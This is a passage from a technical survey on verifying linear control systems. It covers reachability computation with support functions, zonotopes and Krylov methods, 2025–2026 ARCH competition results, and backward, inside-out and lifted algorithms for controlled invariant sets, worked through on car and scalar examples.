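For the car, the support in the direction (1, 0) is the largest position. After 20 steps of 0.25 seconds, the direction has become (1, −5), so the program bounds q − 5v, the position five seconds earlier of a car moving at constant speed. Checking whether the car can reach the wall requires a bound on q itself. The changing directions also tend to align over a long horizon, as in the ellipsoidal method of Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya. Le Guernic and Girard instead report the support in the same direction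 ℓ at every step.

Varaiya's scheme extends easily to systems whose matrix changes over time, whereas with fixed directions, as in the 2006 algorithm, the program must recompute the earlier input terms every time the matrix changes.

Althoff and Frehse studied how much computation this takes for systems that switch between several linear models at known times. With support functions alone, the computation grows with the square of the number of switches. They therefore split the reachable set into two parts, using support functions for the effect of the initial states, which may form an irregular set, and zonotopes for the accumulated effect of the inputs. A zonotope can pass through a switch as a whole, and if the program limits the number of generators in each zonotope, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of switches.

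They tested this on a voltage converter with four state variables. For 1,000 switches, the pure support-function method took 1,150 seconds. Using zonotopes for the inputs between two switches reduced this to 269 seconds, and using them for all accumulated inputs reduced it to 71.5 seconds. The fastest version was less precise, and its bounds diverged when they cut the number of generators too far. Each cut in the number of generators introduces an approximation that carries into the next switch, which brings back the wrapping effect.

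Combining zonotopes with support functions also helps for systems without switching. For a helicopter model with 28 variables and 1,000 steps, computing the input effects in all axis and diagonal directions took 12.27 seconds with support functions alone. It took 0.26 seconds when the program first built a zonotope with at most 280 generators and then evaluated its support. The resulting bounds were tight along the axes but not along the diagonals.

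### Systems with thousands of variables

For very large systems, even computing Φ = e^(τA) is difficult. The matrix A is often mostly zeros, because each part of a structure or circuit interacts only with its neighbours, but e^(τA) usually has no zeros. Storing such a matrix for a million variables would take eight terabytes of memory.

Krylov methods compute the product of e^(τA) with each vector v the program needs, without computing e^(τA) itself. They approximate e^(τA)v by a linear combination of v, Av, A²v and so on, using up to perhaps a hundred vectors. In the subspace these vectors span, a small matrix H replaces A, and its exponential is easy to compute. The program then enlarges the result by a bound on the error so that it contains the exact set.

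Earlier Krylov methods for reachability required constant or piecewise constant inputs. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (Althoff, 2017) extended the approach to inputs that vary arbitrarily within bounds and applied it to a model of a steel bridge under wind and traffic. The model has 5,040 state variables, but a subspace of about 120 dimensions was accurate to machine precision. Each time step took 54 seconds, compared with 489 seconds for the older method.

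The bridge model is hard to analyze because of its short time step as well as its number of variables. Its fastest vibrations required a step of one ten-millionth of a second. At 54 seconds of computation per step, covering a tenth of a millisecond takes about 15 hours, and a full second would take about 17 years.

*Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-Dimensional Sets and High-Dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov et al., 2018) keeps the large matrix but divides the state variables into small blocks. Each block has its own low-dimensional set, and the set for one block at a later time is a Minkowski sum of contributions from all the blocks. The program can skip any block that the safety condition does not involve. The method loses relationships between blocks, so two variables that start out equal are treated as independent if they belong to different blocks. But it scales to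 tens of thousands of variables, which other tools for continuous time could not handle.

Bak, Tran and Johnson (2019) analysed the largest system, with one billion state variables, in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*. They combined Krylov simulation with a restriction to the relevant outputs. They call this an extreme case that depends on the structure of the problem.

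### Choosing the time step automatically

Users of these methods have to choose a time step before they know how close the system will come to failure. A step that is too large causes a false alarm, and one that is too small wastes computing time.

Wetzlinger and colleagues automate the choice by computing two bounds on the support. The upper bound comes from an outer approximation. The lower bound comes from trajectories whose input stays constant during each step, since the system can certainly follow those. Suppose failure means that ℓ·x exceeds b:

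- if the upper bound stays at or below b throughout, the system is safe;
- if the lower bound exceeds b at some time, the system is unsafe, and the program returns an initial state and inputs that lead to failure;
- otherwise, the program repeats the computation with a smaller time step.

In the car example, if the wall is at 2.1 metres, the upper bound eventually falls below 2.1. If the wall is at 1.9 metres, the lower bound eventually exceeds 1.9, and full acceleration is the counterexample. Both bounds converge to the exact value, so the process ends unless the reachable set just touches the boundary of the failure region.

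The method also covers convex failure sets other than half-spaces. A reachable set R and a failure set L intersect exactly when R ⊕ (−L) contains the origin. If the support function of this sum is negative in even one direction, the two sets do not intersect. A search procedure from computational geometry picks the directions to try.

Bjørn and colleagues vary the time step within one run. Their program takes large steps while the reachable set is far from failure. If a step is too coarse to prove safety, the program undoes it and tries a smaller one. Each available step is twice as long as the next smaller one, so the program computes one matrix exponential and obtains the others by squaring. An error in an input term stays in the running sum for the rest of the run, whereas the error from the initial set's curvature affects only the current interval. The method therefore combines small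 and large steps for the inputs. Bjørn and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed other leading tools on a set of large benchmark models. A run's results apply only to the safety condition it was given, so a new condition requires a new run.

### Current tools and competition results

Developers of reachability software compare their programs every year in the ARCH friendly competition, which runs all tools on the same machine and does not rank them. In 2021, CORA, HyDRA, JuliaReach and SpaceEx entered the category for linear systems (Althoff, Ábrahám and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*). SpaceEx, which Girard, Le Guernic and Maler helped develop, did not take part in 2025 or 2026, when only CORA (written in MATLAB) and JuliaReach (in Julia) competed.

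The older algorithms are still in use. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2006 zonotope algorithm, the support-function algorithm of Le Guernic and Girard, and the block decomposition among the algorithms in JuliaReach.

One benchmark models heat spreading through a block and asks for the highest temperature at its centre. The number of state variables depends on how finely the model divides the block. The table compares the 2026 times, in seconds, with those that Althoff, Forets and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, published a year earlier. CORA covers all times, while the JuliaReach figures are for sampling instants only:

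| State variables | CORA, 2025 | CORA, 2026 | JuliaReach, 2025 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.77 | 3.04 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 8,000 | 49.2 | 21.8 | 97 | 95.6 |
| 125,000 | 2,447 | 1,193 | 3,217 | 3,180 |
| 1,000,000 | not solved | not solved | not solved | not solved |

In 2026, CORA switched to an algorithm combining Krylov methods with support functions for the two larger systems it solved, and its times roughly halved. The benchmark is a favourable case because it has no inputs, its only uncertainty is the starting temperature of one region, and it concerns a single output.

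Time-varying inputs and coverage of continuous time can greatly increase computation time. For a model of a vibrating beam with 2,000 state variables and a load that varies arbitrarily within 1% of its nominal value, CORA took 68 seconds in 2026. JuliaReach took 6.5 seconds to check only the roughly 10,000 sampling instants, but it needed ten million steps and 869 seconds to cover all times. When the load was uncertain but constant, JuliaReach covered all times in 3.7 seconds.

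Switching between dynamics can make reachable sets harder to compute than a large number of state variables does. For a spacecraft model with only four state variables, CORA needed 239 seconds and JuliaReach produced no result when the spacecraft could abort its approach at any moment during the first four hours.

Developers often tune their tools for known benchmarks, so the organisers also generate random systems that the developers have not seen, and place the failure sets close to the reachable sets. The largest system had 1,000 state variables in 2025 and 5,000 in 2026. CORA solved the 5,000-variable problem in 27 seconds but took 37 seconds for one with 100 variables, so the difficulty depends heavily on the particular problem. The organisers chose the matrices to make every random system strongly stable, so errors eventually die out as the computation moves forward. The times are therefore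 weak evidence of how the tools would perform on unstable systems such as the running example.

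## The backward recursion for the largest controlled invariant set

To find the safe region, a program can work backward from the constraint set K and let the controller choose a new input at every step. Bertsekas's 1972 paper *Infinite Time Reachability* contains the standard method. Let Pre(S) be the set of states that some allowed input sends into S in one step:

Pre(S) = {x : Ax + Bu is in S for some u in U}.

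The recursion starts from K(0) = K and repeats

K(k+1) = K ∩ Pre(K(k)).

K(1) contains the states in K from which the controller can keep the state in K for one more step, K(2) contains those from which it can do so for two more steps, and so on. Bertsekas and Rhodes had treated the same problem over a finite number of steps a year earlier, in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971).

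The sets can only shrink. If two consecutive sets are equal, all later ones equal them too. Every state in that set then has an input that leads back into it, so the set is controlled invariant. It is also the largest such set in K, because no round can remove a state that belongs to a controlled invariant set D inside K. Suppose D lies in K(k). Every state in D has an input that leads to D, and therefore to K(k), so D also lies in K(k+1). *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses this induction for a system with finitely many states, where the recursion always stops because each round either removes a state or changes nothing.

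The binary Bellman iteration does the same computation with labels. One round gives a pair (s,a) the value 0 exactly when s is in K and the next state has at least one action whose current value is 0. If S is the set of states that have an action with value 0 before the round, the corresponding set after the round is K ∩ Pre(S). Starting from b = 0, which labels everything safe, the first round gives K(0), the second K(1), and so on. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) describes the complement of K(k) as the states from which disturbances can force a failure within k steps.

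Computing S_safe also gives a controller, which at each state x in S_safe may use any allowed input u for which Ax + Bu is in S_safe. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) state in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that every feedback law that keeps the system in K forever chooses its inputs from this set. In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and failure when |x| exceeds 3, the inputs with b* = 0 at x = 0.5 form the interval [−1, 0].

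### One step with polytopes

Suppose the inequalities Hx ≤ h describe the current set and H_u u ≤ h_u describe the allowed inputs. Biel writes the conditions on the state and the input together:

HAx + HBu ≤ h and H_u u ≤ h_u.

The solutions (x, u) form a polyhedron in the combined space of states and inputs. Pre is the projection of this polyhedron onto the state variables.

Fourier–Motzkin elimination computes the projection by removing one input u at a time. It keeps the inequalities that do not contain u and solves each of the others for u, which gives a lower or an upper bound. A u that satisfies these bounds exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so the method replaces the bounds with one inequality for each pair of a lower and an upper bound.

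In the running example, the first step starts from these inequalities:

- 2x + u ≤ 3 and u ≤ 1, which bound u from above by 3 − 2x and 1;
- 2x + u ≥ −3 and u ≥ −1, which bound u from below by −3 − 2x and −1.

The inequality −1 ≤ 3 − 2x gives x ≤ 2, and −3 − 2x ≤ 1 gives x ≥ −2. The other two pairs hold for every x. Hence Pre(K) = [−2, 2], and since this interval lies inside K, it is also K(1).

The program then adds the inequalities of K and removes the redundant ones with linear programs. Finally, it tests whether the set has changed. Since K(k+1) always lies in K(k), it only has to check that every point of K(k) satisfies every inequality of K(k+1), which takes one more linear program per inequality.

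### Three steps for a car between two walls

A car moves between walls at −5 and 5 metres, with a speed limit of 3 m/s and an acceleration of at most 1 m/s² in either direction. The controller picks an acceleration u once per second, so the position q and velocity v update as q⁺ = q + v + u/2 and v⁺ = v + u.

In the first step, the upper bounds on u are 1, 3 − v and 2(5 − q − v), and the lower bounds are −1, −3 − v and 2(−5 − q − v). Eliminating u gives nine inequalities, three of which are always true. The inequality −1 ≤ 2(5 − q − v) gives q + v ≤ 5.5, and its mirror image gives q + v ≥ −5.5. The other four, such as v ≤ 4, hold everywhere in K, so K(1) is the original rectangle with two corners cut off.

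The new inequality has a simple meaning. A car that brakes fully for one second from speed v moves forward by v − 1/2, and its new position must not exceed 5. The next two steps add the same condition for two and three seconds of braking:

| Set | New inequality (its mirror image also applies) | Largest permitted q at v = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| K(0) | q ≤ 5 and v ≤ 3 | 5 |
| K(1) | q + v ≤ 5.5 | 2.5 |
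| K(2) | q + 2v ≤ 7 | 1 |
| K(3) | q + 3v ≤ 9.5 | 0.5 |
| K(4) | q + 4v ≤ 13, redundant | 0.5 |

The state q = 1, v = 3 is in K(2) but not in K(3). Under full braking, the car's position is 3.5, then 5, then 5.5, so it stays between the walls for two steps and goes past one on the third.

The fourth inequality is redundant because K(3) and the speed limit together imply q + 4v ≤ 12.5. Therefore K(4) = K(3), so the recursion stops, and K(3) is the exact safe region of the sampled system.

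For the real car this region is slightly too large. It contains the state q = 2, v = 2.5, from which full braking puts the car exactly at the wall, at 5 metres, after two seconds and again after three. Between those times the car passes the wall and reaches 5.125 metres, because stopping from 2.5 m/s takes v²/2 = 3.125 metres.

### How the cost grows

Each step in the car example adds at most two useful inequalities. In the worst case, elimination takes far more computation. If half of m inequalities bound the input from above and half from below, removing that input leaves m²/4 inequalities. A system with 100 inequalities can produce 2,500 after the first input is removed and over 1.5 million after the second. Most of them may be redundant, but the program has to check which ones are.

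The recursion repeats this elimination at every step, and Rungger and Tabuada warn that the worst-case cost grows exponentially with the number of steps. They did not see such growth in their experiment with a rotorcraft model, which had two position and two velocity variables and up to ten rectangular obstacles. The obstacles make K non-convex, so the program stores it as a list of polytopes. In one run, with five obstacles and disturbances of up to 10% of the maximum acceleration, the program could stop after three steps because the change in the sets was within its tolerance of 0.01.

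The number of state variables is usually the tighter limit. Anevlavis and Tabuada (2019), in *Computing controlled invariant sets in two moves*, timed the recursion in the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, a widely used MATLAB package, on random polytopes with two inequalities per state variable. These are the average times for only five steps:

| State variables | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 0.30 s |
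| 4 | 0.93 s |
| 5 | 24.3 s |
| 6 | 1,384 s |
| 7 | stopped after 4 hours |

With more than three variables, the recursion had usually not converged after five steps, so the sets it produced were not controlled invariant.

Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues found similar results for a structured system, a truck pulling several trailers, in *An enhanced hierarchy for (robust) controlled invariance*. With one trailer and three state variables, the toolbox found the largest controlled invariant set in about 1 second, and with two trailers and five variables, in 4.5 seconds. With three trailers and seven variables, it ran for about 1,400 seconds and had not converged after 100 steps. Forward tools, in contrast, handle some linear systems with thousands of variables in less than a minute.

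The difference comes mainly from the intersection with K. If A is invertible, Pre(S) equals A⁻¹(S ⊕ (−BU)), so every step needs both a Minkowski sum and an intersection. Zonotopes handle only the sum well, and polytopes in half-space form handle only the intersection well.

### Sets that never stop shrinking

In the running example, if K(k) is the interval [−r, r], then K(k+1) has half-width (r + 1)/2. The half-widths are 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, the same bounds as in the binary Bellman iteration. The half-width of K(k) is 1 + 2/2ᵏ, which never reaches 1, so the recursion never terminates.

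Every intermediate set K(k) contains states from which no sequence of inputs can keep the system safe forever. From the edge of K(k), even the largest input toward zero moves the state to the edge of K(k−1), which is outside K(k).

Rungger and Tabuada consider such outer approximations of little use by themselves, however accurate, because a set computed before the recursion finishes does not in general yield a controller that keeps the system in K.

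Rounding can make a recursion that never finishes appear to finish. In an example from Biel, the dynamics are x₁⁺ = 1.5x₁ + u and x₂⁺ = x₁ − 1.5x₂, with |u| ≤ 5 and both state variables between −10 and 10. Biel reports that the recursion finishes after 33 steps, but in exact arithmetic it would never finish. Two steps of the dynamics turn x₂ into 2.25x₂ + u, so two steps of the recursion turn a bound c on |x₂| into (c + 5)/2.25. Starting from 10, the bounds are 6.67, 5.19, 4.53 and so on, approaching 4 without reaching it.

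After 32 steps, the bound is still about 0.00001 above 4. The program presumably stopped because its equality test ignores differences this small. The error is too small to see in a plot, but the computed set contains a thin layer of states from which no control can keep the system safe. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2023) attributes many of the difficulties in computing such sets to the infinite precision that the boundary requires.

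### Adding a disturbance

Suppose the system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where the disturbance w can take any value in a set W. The controller observes x and picks u before it knows w. A state therefore belongs to the robust version of Pre(S) if some u puts Ax + Bu + w in S for every w in W, or equivalently, if some u puts Ax + Bu in the Minkowski difference S ⊖ W. The program first shrinks the target from S to S ⊖ W and then continues as before. *Infinite Time Reachability* states the recursion in this robust form from the start.

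If we add a disturbance with |w| ≤ δ to the running example, the half-width r becomes (r − δ + 1)/2 at the next step. For δ = 0.25, the half-widths are 3, 1.875, 1.3125, 1.03125 and so on, converging to 0.75. In general the limit is 1 − δ, because part of the control input has to offset the disturbance.

This formula holds only up to δ = 0.5. An interval must have a half-width of at least δ to contain all the states that one disturbance can produce. For δ = 0.6, the recursion gives half-widths of 3, 1.7, 1.05, 0.725 and 0.5625. The last is less than δ, so the next set is empty. No state is safe, although 1 − δ is still 0.4.

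A disturbance can also keep the recursion from stopping. Rungger and Tabuada work through a two-dimensional example in which x₁⁺ = x₂ + w and x₂⁺ = x₁ + x₂ + u + w, with |u| ≤ 100 and |w| ≤ 1. The set K is the triangle

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, 3x₁ − x₂ ≥ 50, x₂ ≥ 26.

Subtracting the disturbance tightens the three bounds to 98, 52 and 27. Before the disturbance acts, the next state must therefore satisfy x₂⁺ ≥ 27 and 3x₁⁺ ≥ 52 + x₂⁺, so x₁⁺ must be at least 79/3 = 26⅓. This undisturbed x₁⁺ equals the current x₂, so the lower bound on x₂ rises from 26 to 26⅓. The other two sides of the triangle do not change.

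The next bound is 26 4/9, and the limit is 26.5. Each step cuts the gap between the bound and the limit to a third of its size, so the recursion never finishes. If we remove the disturbance, all of K is controlled invariant, so the recursion stops at once.

### Conditions for convergence and stopping

Under Bertsekas's compactness condition, the sets K(k) converge to the safe region. More precisely, if the safe region is not empty, any open set that contains it also contains K(k) for all large enough k. The recursion can therefore approximate the safe region from outside as closely as we like, even if it never stops.

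For linear systems without an input, researchers know exactly when the recursion stops. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) credits Gilbert and Tan, and later Kolmanovsky and Gilbert, with sufficient conditions, and Ahmadi and Günlük with conditions that are also necessary. One of Biel's examples is the system x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ and x₂⁺ = x₁ − 0.5x₂, again with both variables between −10 and 10. The first step adds the condition |x₁ − 0.5x₂| ≤ 10. One step later, x₁ − 0.5x₂ equals 0.25x₂, whose absolute value is at most 2.5, so the condition holds from then on and the recursion stops.

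A linear system is controllable if unlimited inputs could steer it from any state to any other. If it has one input, a change of coordinates and a redefined input v turn it into a chain, in which z₁⁺ = z₂, z₂⁺ = z₃ and so on, up to zₙ⁺ = v. Rungger and Tabuada note that the recursion stops when there is no disturbance and, in these coordinates, the limits on the state and the input form a box or a finite union of boxes.

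For a single box, the reason is that z₁ at the next step equals the present z₂, so z₂ must satisfy the limits on z₁ as well as its own. One step later, the same limits apply to z₃. After at most n steps, every limit has reached v, which the controller chooses.

The running example does not meet this condition. Its redefined input is v = 2x + u, so the limit |u| ≤ 1 becomes |v − 2x| ≤ 1. This is a slanted strip in the plane of x and v, which no finite union of boxes can represent. For general polytopes, the recursion is not guaranteed to stop, though it does stop in the car example.

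### What an algorithm can decide

When K and U are polytopes with rational coefficients and the program uses exact arithmetic, the recursion eventually removes every doomed state and never removes a safe one. Removing a state therefore proves that failure from it is unavoidable, but no finite number of steps proves that a remaining state is safe unless the sets stop changing. In the running example, x = 1 belongs to every K(k), but after any given number of steps, K(k) also contains some doomed states just above 1. Proving that 1 is safe requires a different argument, such as finding a controlled invariant set that contains it.

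The recursion can also prove that no safe state exists. If the safe region is empty, some K(k) is also empty, because nested sets that are closed, bounded and nonempty always have a point in common.

When K and U are convex and there is no disturbance, we can check whether the safe region is empty by solving a single linear program. Anevlavis and Tabuada use a fixed-point theorem to show that a non-empty safe region must contain an equilibrium, a state x that some input u keeps in place, so that x = Ax + Bu. The linear program therefore only needs to search for an equilibrium in K. We can also show that an equilibrium exists by averaging the states and inputs along a trajectory that stays in K. Over N steps, the average next state differs from the average state by (x_N − x₀)/N, which goes to zero as N grows. The averages stay in K and U because both sets are convex, and any limit of them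 is an equilibrium.

The shortcut can fail for non-convex sets. If x⁺ = −x and K is the union of [−3, −1] and [1, 3], every state in K is safe, but the only equilibrium, 0, is outside K.

Exact answers are harder to get in continuous time. In *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Dantam and Pouly (2021) prove that an algorithm can decide whether inputs between −1 and 1 can steer a system from the origin to a given point, provided the system has two state variables, one input and real eigenvalues. The car is such a system. For two-variable systems in general, and for any number of variables with a time limit, their proof relies on Schanuel's conjecture about transcendental numbers.

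If the target is a hyperplane and the system has only one possible input, deciding whether the system can reach the target is at least as hard as the continuous Skolem problem. That problem is to decide whether one coordinate of a solution of ẋ = Ax ever becomes zero, and it was still open when Dantam and Pouly wrote their paper. This matters for safety because a system with only one possible input is bound to fail exactly when its trajectory reaches the failure set.

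A program can avoid these difficulties if the user accepts a small violation of the limits. Rungger and Tabuada compare K(k) with K(k+n), where n is the number of state variables, and stop when every point of K(k) is within a distance ε of K(k+n). For a controllable system, this happens after finitely many steps. Their algorithm then either proves that no safe state exists or returns a slightly enlarged set that is controlled invariant if the limits on the state and the input are relaxed by an amount δ proportional to ε.

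For the running example with ε = 0.125, the algorithm stops after computing half-widths of 1.25 and 1.125. It returns [−1.25, 1.25], which is controlled invariant if the input limit is raised from 1 to 1.25. An engineer could use this result by fitting a slightly stronger motor. With the original limit, no sequence of inputs can keep a state between 1 and 1.25 safe.

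## Invariant sets that are safe whenever the computation stops

The backward recursion starts from all of K and removes doomed states, so some doomed states may remain if it stops early. The opposite approach starts from a small controlled invariant set C(0) inside K, the seed, and applies the same step:

C(k+1) = K ∩ Pre(C(k)).

C(1) contains the seed, because every state in the seed has an input that keeps the system in the seed. C(1) is also controlled invariant, because each of its states has an input that leads into the seed, which is part of C(1). The same argument applies at every later step, so the sets grow and are all safe. Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets*, call this the inside-out algorithm. An engineer can stop it after any step and build a controller from the current set.

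In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and failure when |x| exceeds 3, the point 0 can serve as the seed. After k steps the half-width is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the sets pass through the same intervals as the earlier backward computation from the target [−0.5, 0.5]. The recursion from outside gives a half-width of 1 + 2/2ᵏ. Running both for ten steps shows that the edge of the safe region lies between 0.999 and 1.002.

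The expansion corresponds to the binary Bellman iteration started from a guess that marks only the seed as safe, so labels change only from unsafe to safe. The union of all the sets C(k) is the region of a solution, because if an action takes a state into the union, it takes that state into some C(k), and the state therefore belongs to C(k+1). Here the union is the open interval (−1, 1), so the expansion never reaches the endpoints.

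### When the expansion finds the whole safe region

Some seeds never grow, even when a larger safe set exists. Liu and Ozay analyse the scalar system x⁺ = αx + u + w, where w is a disturbance. Suppose α = 0.5, |u| ≤ 0.5, |w| ≤ 1 and K = [−3, 3]. All of K is safe, since the input −0.5 takes x = 3 to at most 2. The seed [−1, 1] is controlled invariant, but it does not grow. The next state is in [−1, 1] under every disturbance only if αx + u = 0, which the controller can achieve only when |x| ≤ 1. The slightly larger seed [−1.1, 1.1] grows to half-widths of 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, and fills K at the fifth step.

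Liu and Ozay assume that the seed, the disturbance set and the limits on state and input are convex, closed and bounded. They prove that if some C(k) contains the seed in its interior, meaning that the set has grown in every direction, the sets converge to the largest controlled invariant set, and the distance to it shrinks at least exponentially. For polytopes, one linear program is enough to check the interior condition.

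The proof mixes trajectories. Suppose there is no disturbance, and let x be a state that the expansion has reached and y any safe state. One input sequence steers x into the seed, and another of the same length keeps y in the safe region. Because the system is linear, mixing the two sequences in the proportions 1 − α and α steers the state (1 − α)x + αy to the same mixture of the two end states. If α is small, this mixture is close to the seed, so it lies inside a set that the expansion has already reached. The expansion therefore also reaches (1 − α)x + αy, which is a fraction α of the way from x to y. Repeating the argument from there shows that the expansion gets as close to y as we like.

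For a controllable system without a disturbance, a single equilibrium is enough as a seed if it lies strictly inside the state and input limits. With a disturbance, the seed must be large enough to absorb it. One of Liu and Ozay's examples has two state variables, limited to |x₁| ≤ 4 and |x₂| ≤ 2, and a small disturbance. Their seed was the largest controlled invariant set inside a box one tenth as wide. After two steps the expansion contained the seed in its interior, and after 16 steps it had reached the largest set. The distance to the largest set after k steps stayed below 4.61 × 0.8ᵏ, but they fitted this curve afterwards, and the theorem does not give the number of steps needed in advance.

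In *On the Computation of Viable Polytopes for Linear Systems*, Gao and Lygeros grow a controlled invariant polytope for a continuous-time system. A polytope is controlled invariant for such a system exactly when, at each corner, some allowed input gives a velocity that does not point out of the polytope. Their algorithm starts from an equilibrium and repeatedly replaces a corner with new points closer to the corners of K, keeping the polytope controlled invariant. The algorithm can fail to grow beyond its starting point. For example, if the system only rotates the plane and K is the square [−1, 1]², the safe region is the unit disc, but the algorithm returns only the point 0 because rotation carries the corners of any polygon outside that polygon.

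### Linear programs instead of Minkowski sums

Each step of the expansion still needs a projection or a Minkowski sum, so the expansion is no easier to compute in high dimensions than the recursion from outside. In *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy*, Fiacchini and Alamir (2018) report that a standard toolbox took over 40 seconds to project a random polytope from ten dimensions to five, and over 15 minutes from twelve to six. Their method avoids both operations.

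The method starts from a simple set Ω, such as a box, which need not be invariant. The only requirement is that every state in Ω can return to Ω in exactly N steps without leaving K. The states that can reach Ω within N steps then form a controlled invariant set, because a state k steps away can move to one k − 1 steps away, and a state that arrives in Ω can start another N-step return. Since K and U are convex, the convex hull of these states is also controlled invariant.

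For the car between walls at −5 and 5 metres, with |u| ≤ 1 and one-second steps, let Ω be the box |q| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1. This box is not controlled invariant, because from q = 1 and v = 1 the car reaches q = 1.5 after one step even under full braking. But every state in Ω can return to Ω in two steps. If the car starts at (q, v) and accelerates at −v for two seconds, it is at rest at q + v/2 after one second and back at q with velocity −v after two. A box of the same shape can be only half as wide if every state must return in one step, and 1.5 times as wide if three steps are allowed.

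A linear program can find such plans by solving for one linear formula that turns the starting state into N inputs, such as u₁ = u₂ = −v in the car example. The formula works if the polytope Ω = {x : Hx ≤ h} lies inside another polytope {x : Gx ≤ g}, whose inequalities express the state and input limits along the way and the return to Ω. By Farkas' lemma, this is true exactly when a matrix T without negative entries satisfies TH = G and Th ≤ g. The program can solve for T and the formula's coefficients together. It can also find the largest multiple of Ω that works. To keep the problem linear, it leaves Ω fixed and finds the smallest factor by which the state and input limits can be multiplied.

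Restricting the plans to linear formulas could make the result too small, but in 1,000 random systems with up to 12 state variables, the relative error of the computed multiple was mostly between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴.

The linear program also avoids listing corners. With N = 2, Fiacchini and Alamir's computation took less than 12 seconds on a laptop for 40 state variables and 20 inputs, while a method that checks every corner took over 160 seconds for 15 variables. A 15-step computation for 20 state variables and 10 inputs took under two seconds.

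The program leaves the final invariant set implicit, so a controller tests whether a state belongs to it by solving another linear program, which splits the state into parts that reach Ω after different numbers of steps. With 30 state variables, 15 inputs and N = 10, this second program has 1,165 unknowns. Its solution also includes a suitable input for the current step.

Fiacchini and Alamir measured how much of the safe region they had found by testing a large system with a known answer. They built it by combining 15 independent two-variable systems and hid the structure with a random change of coordinates. They then compared how far the computed and true sets extend in 100 random directions. The computed set was closer to the true one with N = 10 than with N = 5. This test may be easier than a typical 30-variable problem, because they chose systems for which the recursion stops within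 five steps. The method also assumes no disturbance.

### Lifting to a space with a closed formula

For a controllable system in chain form, z₁⁺ = z₂, …, zₙ⁺ = v, the recursion from outside stops if the limits form a box. Anevlavis and Tabuada extend this to general polytopes by treating a polytope as a union of infinitely many boxes. For example, in the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, any nonnegative λ₁ and λ₂ with λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 1 define the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ λ₁, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ λ₂. Adding λ₁ and λ₂ as variables lifts the problem to a higher-dimensional space where each fixed λ gives a box.

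Their 2019 method keeps the state in a single box forever. In *A simple hierarchy for computing controlled invariant sets*, Anevlavis and Tabuada (2020) let the state move through a loop of L boxes. They prove that the recursion in the lifted space stops after n + L − 1 steps and give a formula for the result, so a program can compute it without iterating. Projecting the lifted set onto the original variables gives a controlled invariant set, which is nonempty whenever the safe region is nonempty.

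Longer loops tend to give larger sets but take more time. For a system with two state variables and a limited input, they report these figures:

| Loop length L | Share of the safe region's volume | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.6% | 0.32 s |
| 2 | 86.2% | 0.65 s |
| 3 | 89.7% | 1.53 s |
| 4 | 94.8% | 6.98 s |
| 5 | 97.6% | 10.4 s |
| 6 | 99.7% | 21.9 s |

The set for loop length L contains the set for every divisor of L, but the set for L = 3 need not contain the set for L = 2.

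#### Skipping the projection

In larger examples, the projection took almost all the computation time. Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues (2021) show in *Controlled invariant sets* that many applications don't need it. They describe pairs of a state and an input plan that keeps the system safe forever from that state. A state is in the invariant set if it has such a plan.

The method checks an infinite future with finitely many inequalities. It uses a feedback that makes the effect of the starting state vanish after ν steps, and plans with τ free inputs followed by p inputs that repeat forever. Once the inputs repeat, the states repeat too, so checking ν + τ + p time steps is enough.

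In the running example, the feedback u = −2x + c turns the dynamics into x⁺ = c. The simplest plan keeps c constant, so the system moves to c and stays there. The first step requires |c − 2x| ≤ 1, and staying at c requires |c| ≤ 1. A suitable c exists exactly when |x| ≤ 1, so these inequalities describe the whole safe region, which neither recursion reaches in finitely many steps.

The controller does not have to follow the plan. Another controller can propose an input, and a supervisor then solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest input that leads to a state with a safe plan. For example, if the proposed input at x = 0.5 is u = 0.8, the supervisor changes it to 0, because any input above 0 would take the state above 1.

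Without a disturbance, the sets converge exponentially to the largest controlled invariant set as τ grows, if an equilibrium lies in the interior of the limits. A counterexample adapted from Anevlavis and colleagues shows why this condition matters. Let x₁⁺ = x₂ and x₂⁺ = u, with |u| ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ 1 and 1.5x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 2x₂. Every permitted state is safe, but each new value of x₁ must be between half and two thirds of the previous one. A safe trajectory from any state other than 0 therefore shrinks forever without repeating. Since the method considers only inputs that eventually repeat, it finds just the point 0.

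With a disturbance, the computed set can stay smaller than the largest one no matter how long the plans are, because the inputs c are fixed in advance. In the running example with |w| ≤ 0.25, however, the computed set is the largest one. A constant c must satisfy |c| ≤ 0.5, which gives |x| ≤ 0.75, the same bound as the recursion from outside.

Anevlavis and colleagues tested a supervisor on a small quadrotor with a nine-variable linear model. The projection took several seconds, and the supervisor steered the quadrotor around obstacles on its planned path. In a simulation, a ground robot with four state variables discovered its surroundings with a laser scanner, and the program rebuilt the set at every step without a projection. The robot reached its target safely, but without the supervisor it broke its speed limit after 1.2 seconds. However, each 0.1-second step took an average of 2.87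 seconds to compute, which is too slow for a real robot.

### Ellipsoids and polytopes of fixed complexity

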